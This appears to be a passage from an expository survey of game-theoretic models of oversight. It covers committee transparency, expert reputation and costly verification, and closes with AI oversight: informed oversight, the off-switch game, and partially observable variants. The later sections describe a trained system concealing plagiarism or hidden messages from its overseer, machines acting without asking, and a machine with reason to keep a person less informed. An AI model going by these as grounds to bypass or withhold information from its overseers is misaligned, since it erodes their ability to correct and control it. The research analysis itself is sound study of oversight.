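| What the overseer sees | Errors when blue is right | Predicted | Errors when red is right | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 25.3% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 25.3% | 46.1% | 25.3% |
| Everything | 15.8% | 11.4% | 50.7% | 56.1% |

Letting the overseer see everything roughly doubled the errors when red was right and nearly halved them when blue was right, and both differences are statistically significant. The overall error rate rose from 27.0 to 33.3 per cent, not a large rise given standard errors of more than three points on each figure. The effect is clearest in committees where one member was able, the other was weak and their balls differed. When red was right, these committees never made a mistake if the overseer saw only the decision,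 but made one 45 per cent of the time if she saw everything.

In the chats, when only the decision was visible, more than nine members in ten told their partner how able they were, and almost none lied. When the overseer could read the chat, only half made any claim about their ability. Of those, 80 per cent claimed to be able, and about half of these claims were false. Members were still more honest than the theory predicts. Nearly half of the weak members switched their vote when a partner with a different ball claimed to be able, although in theory none would. Switching lowered their earnings by only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average, which may be why so many did it.

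The predictions failed for committees with public votes and private discussions. Able members lied about their ball 19 per cent of the time, and their committees made almost as many mistakes as those with no privacy. An able member has nothing to gain from helping a weak partner vote correctly, because the overseer will then find it harder to tell them apart. Publishing votes while keeping discussions private may therefore encourage less candour than the model predicts.

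An overseer who worries mostly about changing things by mistake might still choose full transparency, because it makes change harder. On the predicted figures, she should prefer full transparency if a mistaken red is more than about 2.2 times as bad for her as a mistaken blue.

A later experiment, reported in Renes and Visser (2024), *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, found less evidence that reputation distorts decisions. Committees of two decided whether to carry out a risky project, and evaluators judged the members' ability without learning how the project turned out, as in the reform example. When the members' private signals conflicted, rejecting the project was the better choice, but carrying it out looked better because it suggested that the members had agreed. Evaluators did give higher marks to committees that went ahead. But committees whose pay depended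 on those marks went ahead with conflicting signals no more often than committees whose pay didn't. Committees in every version of the experiment did respond to chances to raise their expected pay, though less than theory predicts. Renes and Visser also found signs that something other than reputation was distorting decisions among committees whose pay didn't depend on the marks, which could have hidden a difference between the two groups.

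### Publishing what experts are inclined to say

Many real experts have both a bias and a reputation to protect. In the earlier models, knowing an agent's bias let the overseer correct for it, but announcing the bias can weaken the agent's reasons for being honest. In *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026), each member of a panel leans towards one conclusion, perhaps because an industry pays him, and dislikes reporting against it. The public eventually learns the truth and updates its view of each member's ability. If the public knows which way a member leans, it partly excuses a report in that direction as a predictable result of his bias, so he has less to gain from following evidence that points the other way.

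Lukyanov and Salakhov compare three policies for what to disclose once members' reports are final: name each member's leaning, publish only how many members lean each way, or reveal nothing. For the same reports, the count is exactly as useful as the names for working out the truth. It also gives members a stronger incentive, because it increases the reputational reward for reporting against their leaning. In a large panel where hardly anyone does so, the reward is four times as large under secrecy as under naming, and five times as large under the count. The reward is largest under the count because a rare report against a leaning stands out against the known total, and no member can use his own leaning as an excuse.

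### Getting an expert to admit that he doesn't know

Judging experts by results is the obvious remedy, and an experiment on forecasters gives it some support. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, showed each forecaster the colour of a ball's shell and asked them to report it. The evaluator saw the report and the colour of the ball's hidden core, and estimated whether the shell had been a reliable guide to the core. Forecasters who saw an orange shell could falsely report blue, the more common core colour. When 60 per cent of cores were blue, an orange shell still meant a two in three chance of an orange core, and honest reporting was an equilibrium. When 80 per cent were blue, that chance fell to three in seven, and honest reporting was no longer an equilibrium.

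Forecasters were more honest in the first case, as predicted, but many misreported in both. They learned to report honestly in the first case when a computer evaluated them on the assumption that they were honest. Nunnari told Bocconi University that evaluators should judge experts by how accurate they turn out to be, not by the advice itself.

That advice doesn't help with an expert who doesn't know the answer. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) studies experts who face questions that may be impossible to answer. For example, a consultant may have to estimate how customers would react to a price change from data that can't reveal it. Suppose half of all experts are competent, 30 per cent of questions are answerable, and the true answer is yes 60 per cent of the time. Competent experts know the answer to every answerable question and recognise the unanswerable ones. Incompetent experts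 don't know any of the answers and can't tell which questions are answerable.

If everyone were honest, all the incompetent experts would admit ignorance, and so would competent ones with unanswerable questions. An expert who admitted ignorance would therefore be competent with probability 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5) = 0.41. If he guessed yes instead, he would be right 60 per cent of the time, and the overseer would then believe that he had known the answer and was competent. If he was wrong, the overseer could conclude that he hadn't known, and his reputation would be 0.41, the same as if he had admitted it. His expected reputation from guessing is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.41 = 0.76, so everyone who doesn't know guesses. The same reasoning holds for any other numbers.

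The overseer might threaten to treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. Backus and Little rule this out because neither an incompetent expert nor a competent one with an unanswerable question knows the answer, and both have the same chance of guessing it. The overseer therefore can't tell from a wrong guess which of them made it. Without this restriction on beliefs, honesty is sometimes possible, but not with these numbers, because guessing would still be worth 0.6.

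Checking whether the question was answerable helps the overseer tell competent experts from incompetent ones, because only a competent expert knows what the check will show. The table gives each expert's expected reputation from admitting ignorance and from guessing yes, if everyone else is honest. The overseer assumes that anyone caught answering an unanswerable question is incompetent.

| What the overseer checks | Competent expert admits | Competent expert guesses | Incompetent expert admits | Incompetent expert guesses |
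|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Whether the question was answerable | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A competent expert who admits ignorance loses nothing once the overseer learns that nobody could have answered the question. An incompetent expert would like to guess, but most questions are unanswerable, so a guess would usually expose him. If the overseer checks only whether the question could be answered, experts must also care at least slightly about the decision. Otherwise those who know the answer have no reason to give the true one, since nobody will compare it with the facts.

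The result depends on hard questions being common. With these numbers, everyone is honest if at most a third of questions are answerable, or at most about 45 per cent if the overseer also checks the answers. Above that second limit, incompetent experts start to guess, but competent ones still admit when they cannot answer.

Backus and Little suggest that firms with difficult questions should have experts managed by other experts, as in corporate research labs, instead of judging them by results alone. Even without knowing the answer, such a manager can often tell when a consultant is guessing how customers respond to prices, by checking whether prices ever changed in his data.

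## When the overseer can check the facts independently

A manager who checks whether prices ever changed in a consultant's data no longer relies on the consultant's answer. In most of the earlier models, the overseer had to infer the facts from the agent's decision alone, and the agent could respond by changing that decision. He can't change what she finds out for herself, but she won't always have a reason to look.

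### Patrols and alarms

In Lupia and McCubbins's model of oversight, an agency proposes a new policy, and the overseer must accept it or keep the status quo. Policies are points between 0 and 1, and the overseer's loss is the distance between the final policy and her ideal. She knows that the agency has made a proposal, but not where it lies.

The overseer has two ways to find out whether a proposal is better for her than the status quo. She can spend resources to investigate, which always reveals the truth, or she can listen to an informed third party, such as a company that the policy would affect. Political scientists call the first "police patrol" oversight and the second "fire alarm" oversight. The company claims that the proposal is better or worse for her than the status quo. Then, with some fixed probability, an outside source reveals the proposal's actual position, and the company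 is penalized if it lied. If the source reveals nothing, she decides whether to investigate before she accepts or rejects the proposal.

The overseer can learn from the company's message if the company probably wants the same outcome as she does, or if it faces a penalty for lying. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the message is true, but it rules out lies that would gain the company too little to justify risking the penalty. For example, if the company says the proposal is better than the status quo, the proposal can't be only slightly worse. When verification is more likely, a lie is more likely to be penalized, and the overseer may also learn the truth directly.

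The other condition is that making a proposal takes effort for the agency. The agency will then propose only changes big enough to be worth it, so the overseer can rule out proposals very close to the status quo. Lupia and McCubbins find that, except in extreme cases, none of these four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself for her to learn. If all four are missing, she learns nothing without investigating.

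In their numerical example, the overseer's ideal is 0.5, the status quo is 0.2 and the agency's ideal is 0.1. The overseer doesn't know what the agency wants and thinks its proposal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A proposal would then be 0.25 from her ideal on average, while the status quo is 0.3 away, so she accepts. The agency has proposed 0.1, which is 0.4 from her ideal, so accepting leaves her worse off than keeping the status quo.

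If the overseer knew where the proposal was, she would accept it only if it was between 0.2 and 0.8, and her expected loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.21. She will therefore investigate only if doing so adds less than 0.04 to her loss.

Now suppose making a proposal costs the agency 0.05. She can rule out anything between 0.15 and 0.25, but her expected loss from accepting is still only 0.244, so she makes the same mistake. If the cost is 0.1, the agency has nothing to gain from moving policy from 0.2 to 0.1, so the status quo stays. The same cost would deter an agency that wanted 0.25, whose proposal she would have welcomed.

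The next case keeps the cost at 0.05 and adds the company, which wants 0.1, as the agency does. The overseer, however, thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the company wants 0.5. When it falsely tells her that the proposal is better, her expected loss from accepting falls to about 0.16, so she accepts and again loses 0.4. (Lupia and McCubbins get 0.167 from a rougher way of updating her beliefs.) The message also lowers the value of investigating from about 0.04 to less than 0.01, because she now thinks the proposal is probably good. An informant she wrongly trusts can therefore persuade her not to investigate when an investigation would have protected her.

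An expected penalty of 0.1, such as a penalty of 1 with a one in ten chance of discovery, is enough to solve the problem. The company would gain only 0.1 by lying, so it tells the truth, and she rejects the proposal.

### What Congress has built

Lupia and McCubbins find that the US Congress has written several of these conditions into law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to announce a planned rule, invite comments and expose the draft to criticism. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency has to propose testing requirements before it can regulate a chemical. An agency that goes through these steps presumably expects the new rule to make a real difference.

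Congress has also made it easier for outsiders to challenge regulatory decisions. Someone challenging a decision in federal court must normally show damage to their own interests, but environmental statutes let citizens sue over general environmental quality and threats to endangered species. Some agencies have offices that help consumers pay for a challenge.

Congress relies partly on rivalry between interest groups to check what lobbyists tell it. A group's opponents have a reason to expose its inaccurate claims. Groups also have a reason to be accurate because members have little time for lobbyists and may not meet again with a group that misled them. In 1921 Congress created its own auditor, the General Accounting Office, which examines agencies' books and, when members ask, investigates how agencies carry out policy.

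This is good evidence that Congress has the tools, but much weaker evidence that they work. Lupia and McCubbins don't measure how often an alarm changed what Congress did, or how many alarms were false. Congress may also have had other reasons for these rules, such as fairness to the firms that agencies regulate. Lupia and McCubbins conclude only that legislators can, in some cases, learn enough to make the same decision they would have made with all of the agency's knowledge.

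### Why some lies survive

In that model, an outside source exposes a lie with a fixed probability. If the overseer does the checking herself, she must also want to check.

Suppose an agent makes many claims and can lie in any of them. He gains 1 from a lie the overseer misses and loses 4 from a lie she catches. If she checks a share *p* of his claims, he gains an average of (1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p* from each lie. Checking 20 per cent of claims is therefore enough to deter him.

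But suppose each check reduces the overseer's payoff by 0.1, and each lie she misses reduces it by 1. If the agent never lies, she does better not to check. But if she never checks, he does better to lie, which gives her a reason to check again. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise. She will do so only if checking and not checking give her the same expected payoff, which requires 10 per cent of claims to be false. He will do so only if she checks exactly 20 per cent of claims.

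The overseer loses 0.1 per claim, with 0.08 from the lies she misses and 0.02 from checking. If she could commit to checking 20 per cent of claims whatever she expected to find, the agent would have no reason to lie, and she would lose only the 0.02 from checking.

| Cost of a check | Agent's loss if caught | Share of claims she checks | Share of claims that are false | Her loss | Her loss with commitment |
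|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 20% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If the overseer can't commit to checking a set share of claims, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce lying, because the share of false claims depends on her costs and not on the agent's. The harsher penalty only lets her check less. To reduce lying, she has to make checking cheaper or commit to it by handing the job to an auditor who must examine a fixed share of claims.

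For the overseer to check at all, the agent must also have enough opportunities to lie. If only 5 per cent of his claims gave him anything to lie about, he would lie whenever he could, and she would never find it worthwhile to check.

*Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025) studies a more general version. The agent reports a number and always wants the overseer to think it is high. The overseer can check whether the report is true, at a cost the agent doesn't know, but catching a lie doesn't reveal the real number. Whenever reports influence the overseer, agents with numbers above some threshold tell the truth, and agents below the threshold lie by claiming a number above it. The overseer checks every claim above the threshold with some probability.

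Shaver's model has no outside penalty for lying. An agent with a middling number may still be honest, because if the overseer catches him lying, she will think his number is as low as a typical liar's. An agent with the lowest number has nothing to lose by being caught. In a version with three equally likely numbers, this agent keeps lying even as checks become almost free and the overseer checks nearly every report. If he stopped, she would have no reason to check, and he would start lying again.

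### Letting the agent choose what to check

A seller wants a sale whatever his product is like, so his claims alone can't help a buyer decide whether to buy. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) shows that his claims can help her if she can check just one thing about the product after hearing them.

Suppose a machine has four features, each good or bad, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. The machine is worth 1 to the overseer for each good feature and costs 1.5. She can test one feature for free before deciding whether to buy. If the seller says nothing, she tests a feature at random and buys if it is good. Her average gain is 0.75, compared with 0.5 if she bought without testing.

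Now suppose the seller names his two best features, without saying whether either is good, and the buyer tests one of them at random. He can't do better by lying. If only one feature is good, naming it gives him an even chance of a sale, while naming two bad ones gives him none. He sells the machine 70 per cent of the time instead of 50. She gains too, because her average rises to 0.85, compared with 0.90 if she knew all four features.

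She could test a feature he didn't name, but at this price she does better not to. An unnamed feature is good only if both named features are good, so a machine that passed the test would be excellent. But if she relied on that test, she would turn down too many machines worth buying.

| Features the seller names | Prices at which this works | Chance of a sale | Her average gain at a price of 1.5 |
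|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 to 1.67 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.33 to 2.00 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Three | 0.67 to 2.33 | 60% | 0.83 |
| None | 1.00 to 3.00 | 50% | 0.75 |

The seller would most like to name only one feature. But if it passes, the buyer learns only that the machine has at least one good feature, which isn't enough to justify a high price. Naming more features gives her a better chance of picking a bad one to check, so a pass is stronger evidence that the machine is good.

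Ball and Gao prove these results for any number of features, as long as the features are interchangeable beforehand and the seller knows all of them. The seller gains from talking if and only if he prefers one of these equilibria to silence. In the example, he gains at prices above 1 and up to 2.33. At 1 or below, the buyer is willing to buy whatever the test shows. Compared with the seller's favourite of these equilibria, any other equilibrium that is better for one side is worse for the other.

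A buyer who can test only one feature can separate good machines from bad ones only imperfectly. In any equilibrium, a machine with three good features must sell at least three quarters as often as a machine with four, because its seller can make the same claims as the other seller and the buyer will notice the difference only if she happens to test the bad feature.

The overseer's gain also depends on the price being fixed. If the seller in this example could choose the price before learning how good his machine was, he would charge 3 and say nothing useful. The overseer would buy half the time and gain nothing on average.

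The overseer doesn't need to commit to anything here, because testing has no downside for her and she always has a reason to do it. In 2004 the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied a similar problem in which the overseer could commit to a rule for testing and accepting, and found that the best rule would also work without commitment.

### Asking first and inspecting afterwards

An overseer often has many options to choose from and incurs a cost for each one she inspects. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies an overseer who can inspect options herself, ask a better-informed agent to propose one, or do both. The agent has his own favourites and may lie about what an option is worth to her.

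Suppose there are 100 suppliers. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 100 to the overseer and is otherwise worth nothing, and inspecting one costs 0.9. If she searches alone, her average gain is less than 7, because she pays for so many inspections. She does much better if she asks the agent for one name, inspects that supplier, and hires it only if it is worth 100. The agent gains nothing by naming a supplier she will reject, so he names a good one whenever there is one. At least one supplier is good 63 per cent of the time, so her average gain is about 63.

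Inspecting the agent's proposal can also be a mistake. If every supplier were worth about 10 and an inspection cost 20, the overseer would do better to pick one without inspecting.

Finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general, so Hajiaghayi and colleagues ask how well simple rules can do. They consider an overseer who either inspects a single proposal from the agent or picks the option with the highest average value without inspection, whichever is better for her. If asking the agent costs nothing, she gets at least a third of what the best rule would give her, and at least half if all inspections cost the same. The guarantee holds whatever the agent's preferences are, which is useful for an overseer who doesn't know the agent's bias.

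The guarantee only compares her with an overseer who also has to pay for inspections. No rule can guarantee her any fixed share of what she would gain if she knew every value for free. She must also commit to her rule in advance. When asking the agent is costly, Hajiaghayi and colleagues give comparable guarantees for fairly small or very large costs, but the cases in between are still open.

### A review halfway through

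Some evidence becomes available only after a project has started. A research funder can't review progress until it has paid for some. In *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review*, Liu (2026) studies an overseer who funds a project for two periods and gets a good or bad review between them. The agent knows the project's quality and always wants more money. The overseer wants the funding to match the quality, and her loss in each period is the squared difference between the two.

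Suppose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the chance of a good review equals the quality. An obvious plan is to provide the average quality given what she knows, which is 0.5 at first, then 0.67 after a good review or 0.33 after a bad one. Her total loss is then 0.139, compared with 0.167 without a review.

The overseer can do better by asking the agent about quality at the start. He would normally claim the highest quality whatever the truth, but because a review will follow, she can offer terms that remove his reason to exaggerate.

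| Quality he reports | Funding at first | After a good review | After a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

An agent who reports higher quality gets more at first and less later, whatever the review shows. If the true quality is 0.75, he expects 1.1 in total from either report, so the plan relies on him being honest when he is indifferent. The overseer's total loss falls to 0.133.

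The overseer loses 0.053 in the first period and 0.080 in the second, although she has more information in the second. Liu proves that the best plan has this feature for any distribution of quality, as long as better projects are more likely to get good reviews. First-period funding always increases with quality, while funding after a bad review always decreases as quality increases.

The plan requires a great deal of commitment. If the agent reports 0.75 and then gets a bad review, the overseer still knows that the quality is 0.75, because he had no reason to lie. She must still cut the funding to 0.25, because if he expected her to relent, he would report a high quality whatever the truth was. In this example, the plan reduces her loss by only about 4 per cent compared with the obvious plan, so an overseer who doubts that she would follow through loses little by using the review only after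 it arrives.

### Seeing an action without being able to judge it

The overseers in these models can all recognise the truth once they have paid to see it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an AI training problem, informed oversight, in which the overseer may see everything the system produced and still be unable to judge it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) defines the research task as training a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately.

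Suppose a company trains a system to write stories. A human overseer who wants original work reads and scores each story, and the training makes the system more likely to produce whatever scores well. The system writes a good story whose plot is copied from an obscure novel. Even after reading every word, the overseer can't tell that the plot was copied unless she knows the novel. She might have to compare the story with every book ever written to find the one book the system used.

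Reading the story more closely wouldn't help her, because she needs to know how it relates to another book. She also can't infer this from the system's aims, as overseers sometimes could with a known agent. A system trained to get high scores might produce either an original story or a copied one, since both would score equally well.

A more intelligent overseer could have the same problem. In *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), the overseer scores an action by estimating how good it is. If her estimates are at least as good as any the system could make, the system can get the best score only by taking the best action. But the system may have considered something she never thought of when it chose the action, even if she is generally the better thinker.

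One of jessicat's examples is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The system fills in a few squares, and the overseer wants to know whether they are part of any complete solution. She can solve the puzzle herself, but her solution will probably be different, so she can't use it to check the system's squares. In another example, the overseer wants cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. If she can't detect the messages, she has to give every picture the same score.

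A commenter on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, which carries the same text, pointed out that the system in the Sudoku case can prove its squares are right by showing the whole solution, and the overseer can reward it for doing so. With pictures, a short proof can show that there is a hidden message, but not that there is none. Plagiarism is similar, since anyone who has the novel can prove that a story was copied from it, but nobody can easily prove that a story is original. The overseer therefore needs a way to get the evidence against an action, and the system that chose the action may be the only one that has it.

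In the checking game, if checking were worse for the overseer than missing a lie, she would never check, and the agent would always lie. Comparing a story with every book would probably take more effort than catching a copy is worth. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making up for a small chance of detection with a large penalty. Suppose the overseer compares each story with one book chosen at random from a library of a million. If an undetected copy gains the system 1, the penalty for a detected copy has to be about a million to deter copying.

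This works only if the library contains the book the system copied. More generally, Saunders has to assume that the advice available to the overseer always includes something that would expose the concealment. The system must also correctly anticipate the penalty, which is hard if it learns from experience, because the penalty is rare and the system may never have received it. Outside simple cases, the chance of detection is also hard to estimate.

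The overseer could also look at how the system arrived at the story. As jessicat notes, she would have to understand something about how the system thinks, and a complete record of its internal activity might be as hard to judge as the story was. But she wouldn't need to understand all of it. If she could tell that the system was drawing on a particular novel, she would only have to compare the story with that book.

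## When agent and overseer share the same goals

An unbiased doctor wants exactly the number of sessions that suits his patient. In the standard model, this means *b* is zero. The agent can then report *t* exactly, the overseer chooses *t*, and neither loses anything. She can keep the right to override him because she will never want to use it.

This works only if the agent can say everything he knows. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) describes a model by Jäger and colleagues in which the sender has a limited number of messages, so he can't distinguish all the states even though he and the receiver want the same thing. If the doctor could say only "low" or "high", he would do best to switch at 0.5, and the patient's expected loss would be 0.5²/12 = 0.0208. The loss was 0.0308 with two messages and a bias of 0.1, so removing the bias would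 remove only about a third of it.

Even then, letting the doctor decide is an easy remedy, since he knows everything the patient knows. This stops working when each knows something the other doesn't. Gailmard and Patty also modeled private information on both sides, but in their model the parties' aims conflicted as well.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on AI, gives a simple model of shared goals. The agent is a machine, and the overseer is a person who can switch it off. The machine's only aim is to maximise her payoff, but it is unsure what she wants. It can act at once without asking her, propose the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. If the action doesn't go ahead, her payoff is 0.

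Suppose the machine assigns a 90 per cent probability to the action being worth 10 to her and a 10 per cent probability to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected payoff of 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting has an expected payoff of 9, because she knows which case it is and will stop the action if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad for her. The machine learns from her answer whether the action is good, so the reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information can't hurt a decision-maker.

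The case for waiting weakens if she makes mistakes. In this example, the machine should act at once if she would block a good action more than two times in nine. For the same reason, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the machine will do given any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds two reasons why a machine might not defer: it might not value learning, or it might doubt that it will learn what the person really prefers.

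All of this concerns a person who knows at least as much as the machine about whether the action is good.

### A machine that knows something too

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person and a machine each see only part of the situation. In the main example, the person wants to delete some files with the machine's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on only one version, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Both sides get the same payoff, which is 0 if the code doesn't run. The table shows the payoffs if it does.

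| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the machine always asks before running anything, so the person learns nothing about the code from the request. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. The expected payoff is 1. She wrongly refuses legacy code that would have worked on version 1.0 and wrongly approves legacy code that fails on version 2.0.

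Under the best plan, the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The machine therefore acts without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they have the same goals.

Her veto is worth more on modern code than on legacy code. If the machine ran both kinds without asking, the expected payoff would be 0.5. Her veto on modern code adds 1.25 by preventing a crash that happens a quarter of the time. An equally well-informed veto on legacy code would add 0.25, because it would prevent only a harmless failure. But she can't give both well-informed answers, because she can't tell which kind of code the machine is asking about.

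| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The machine runs everything without asking | 0.50 |
| The machine always asks | 1.00 |
| It asks about modern code and discards legacy code | 1.25 |
| It asks about modern code and runs legacy code | 1.75 |
| One side tells the other everything it knows | 2.00 |

The last row requires a message of only one word. If the machine could add "legacy" or "modern" to its question, it could always ask, and she would always answer correctly. Or she could tell the machine her version and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove the general result that if one side can pass on everything it has seen, or has seen nothing useful that the other side doesn't already know, the other side can make the decision alone without any loss. The original off-switch game is the case where the machine's information adds nothing to the person's.

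Without the word, the person has to learn about the code from the request itself. If she understands the plan, she knows that the code is modern whenever the machine asks. In this example, she would give the same answers without that inference. But suppose legacy code on version 1.0 were worth 6 instead of 3. If she judged by the average, she would approve on both versions. Under the best plan, she has to refuse on version 1.0, because the machine asks only when the code is modern, and modern code would crash her computer. The plan is worth 2.5 if she makes that inference and 1.25 if she doesn't.

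### Better informed, less often asked

In these games, more information or more messages never lower the payoff under the best joint plan. But Garber and colleagues show that a machine may defer less as the person becomes better informed.

In their second example, the person has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
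|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine should always ask. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. She then refuses on version 1.0, which prevents the crash, and approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0, so the expected payoff rises to 4/3. If the machine asked about type A as well, the expected payoff would fall to 7/6, because she would refuse type A on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 1.1, where it fails.

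The payoff depends on which combinations end with the code running. Better information makes new sets of combinations achievable, and the best of these may require the machine to ask more or less often. Giving the machine less information can also make it ask less often. Allowing more messages can likewise change how often it asks in either direction. In one family of games, one additional message takes the machine from always asking to almost never doing so. With enough messages to describe everything it sees, the machine can go back to always asking. A limited channel can therefore produce less deference than either no channel or one that can convey everything the machine sees.

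These results describe the best plan the two sides could agree on, which is computationally hard to find in general. Garber and colleagues therefore also consider a person who ignores what a request reveals and goes by the average, as in the altered version of the file example. Because the machine plans around how she decides, giving her more information can lower the payoff: she may use it to change an answer the machine was relying on. The machine could therefore have a reason to keep her less informed, even though its only goals are hers.

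Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the person could raise her payoff in the model and still leave her worse off, because that payoff may not include everything she cares about. In the file example, the machine runs code without permission half the time. If her true payoff from each such run were more than 1.5 below the figure in the table, she would be better off with a machine that always asked.

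One response is to change the machine's payoff so that it asks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the game this way, penalising any first move that permanently removes later options. In the file example, a penalty only for running code without asking isn't enough. A machine that gains nothing by running legacy code does better to discard it than to ask, because her answer would be wrong either way. For the machine always to ask, the penalty must be above 1.5 for running the code and above 0.5 for discarding it. Guaranteeing deference lowers the payoff in the table from 1.75 to 1.

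### Two facts in one score

A channel can be narrow because it has too few words or because an expert has to combine several facts into one score. Bizzotto and Hancart (2025) study the second case in *Simple Communication*. The expert and the decision-maker have identical payoffs, yet they may do worse than if they could commit in advance to how the score works.

Suppose a patient has to choose the length and intensity of her treatment. Her unbiased doctor knows the right values, *x* for length and *y* for intensity, measured as differences from the usual course. As far as she knows, *x* and *y* are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For both people, the loss is four times the squared error in length plus the squared error in intensity. If he told her nothing, her expected loss would be 5.

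He can give her only one number, and at first she takes it to be the sum, *x* + *y*. She does best by setting both length and intensity to half the score. If he reports the sum honestly, her expected loss is 2.5. But when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, an honest score of 1 leads her to choose 0.5 for both, for a loss of 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25. If he reports 1.6 instead, she chooses 0.8 for both, and the loss is 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8, so he misreports the sum to reduce her loss.

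He generally does best by giving length four times as much weight as intensity. Once she realises this, she uses the score mainly to set the length, so he has a reason to raise the weight to 16 times, then 64. The doctor who padded his prescriptions was caught in a similar cycle of adjustments, but this one helps both people. It ends with a score that describes only length, which he reports honestly, and her loss is 1.

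Using the score to report only intensity is also an equilibrium. If she uses the score only to set the intensity, he can't use it to change the length, so he has no reason to misreport the intensity. Since the score then contains no information about length, she is right to leave the length as usual. Her loss is 4. Both would prefer to use the score to communicate about length, but neither can make that switch alone.

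Bizzotto and Hancart prove that this pattern holds whenever the facts are normally distributed. Among scores that are weighted sums of the facts, the only equilibria are the best and the worst. In the example, the bad equilibrium is fragile, because if the patient let the score affect the length even slightly, the same spiral would lead them to the good one.

A number with unlimited decimal places could in principle carry both facts, for example by alternating their digits. Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, rule out such codes by assuming that the overseer can respond only in proportion to the numbers she hears. This assumption is probably closer to how people use scores.

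### How much depends on identical payoffs

Perfect alignment would remove most of the losses in the earlier models, where usually only the agent had private information and the overseer could let an unbiased agent decide. Some loss would remain where the overseer also knows something useful and can't pass it on. In the example with two signals, a patient would lose 0.0556 if she left everything to an unbiased doctor without telling him how her knee had been at home, and 0.0417 if they pooled what they knew.

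Two people can agree on the ideal decision and still have different payoffs. Lipnowski and Ravid describe an owner who must set budgets for two products and can take in only one figure from her manager. They agree on the ideal budgets, but she cares 49 times as much about errors in the first product's budget as about errors in the second's. On a scale where knowing nothing gives her a loss of 100, a manager who shares her priorities leaves her with a loss of 2 if they talk about the first product and 98 if they talk about the second. A manager who cares most about the total budget can credibly report either the total or the difference between the two budgets, and her loss is 50 in both cases. She may therefore prefer a manager with different priorities if she expects that one who shares hers would end up talking about the second product.

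In the file example, the machine's goals can differ somewhat from the person's without changing what it does. Suppose the machine gained a private bonus whenever code ran. It would still follow the best plan if the bonus were below 5, because asking about modern code prevents such a damaging crash. With a bonus of 6, it would run everything without asking, and the person's payoff would fall to 0.5.

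Now suppose she doesn't know whether the bonus is 0 or 6. If she leaves the machine free to bypass her, she gets 1.75 if the bonus is 0 and 0.5 if it is 6. If she prevents it from running anything without permission, she gets 1.25 if the bonus is 0, because the machine discards legacy code, and 1 if it is 6, because the machine asks about everything. She should leave it free only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the bonus is 0.
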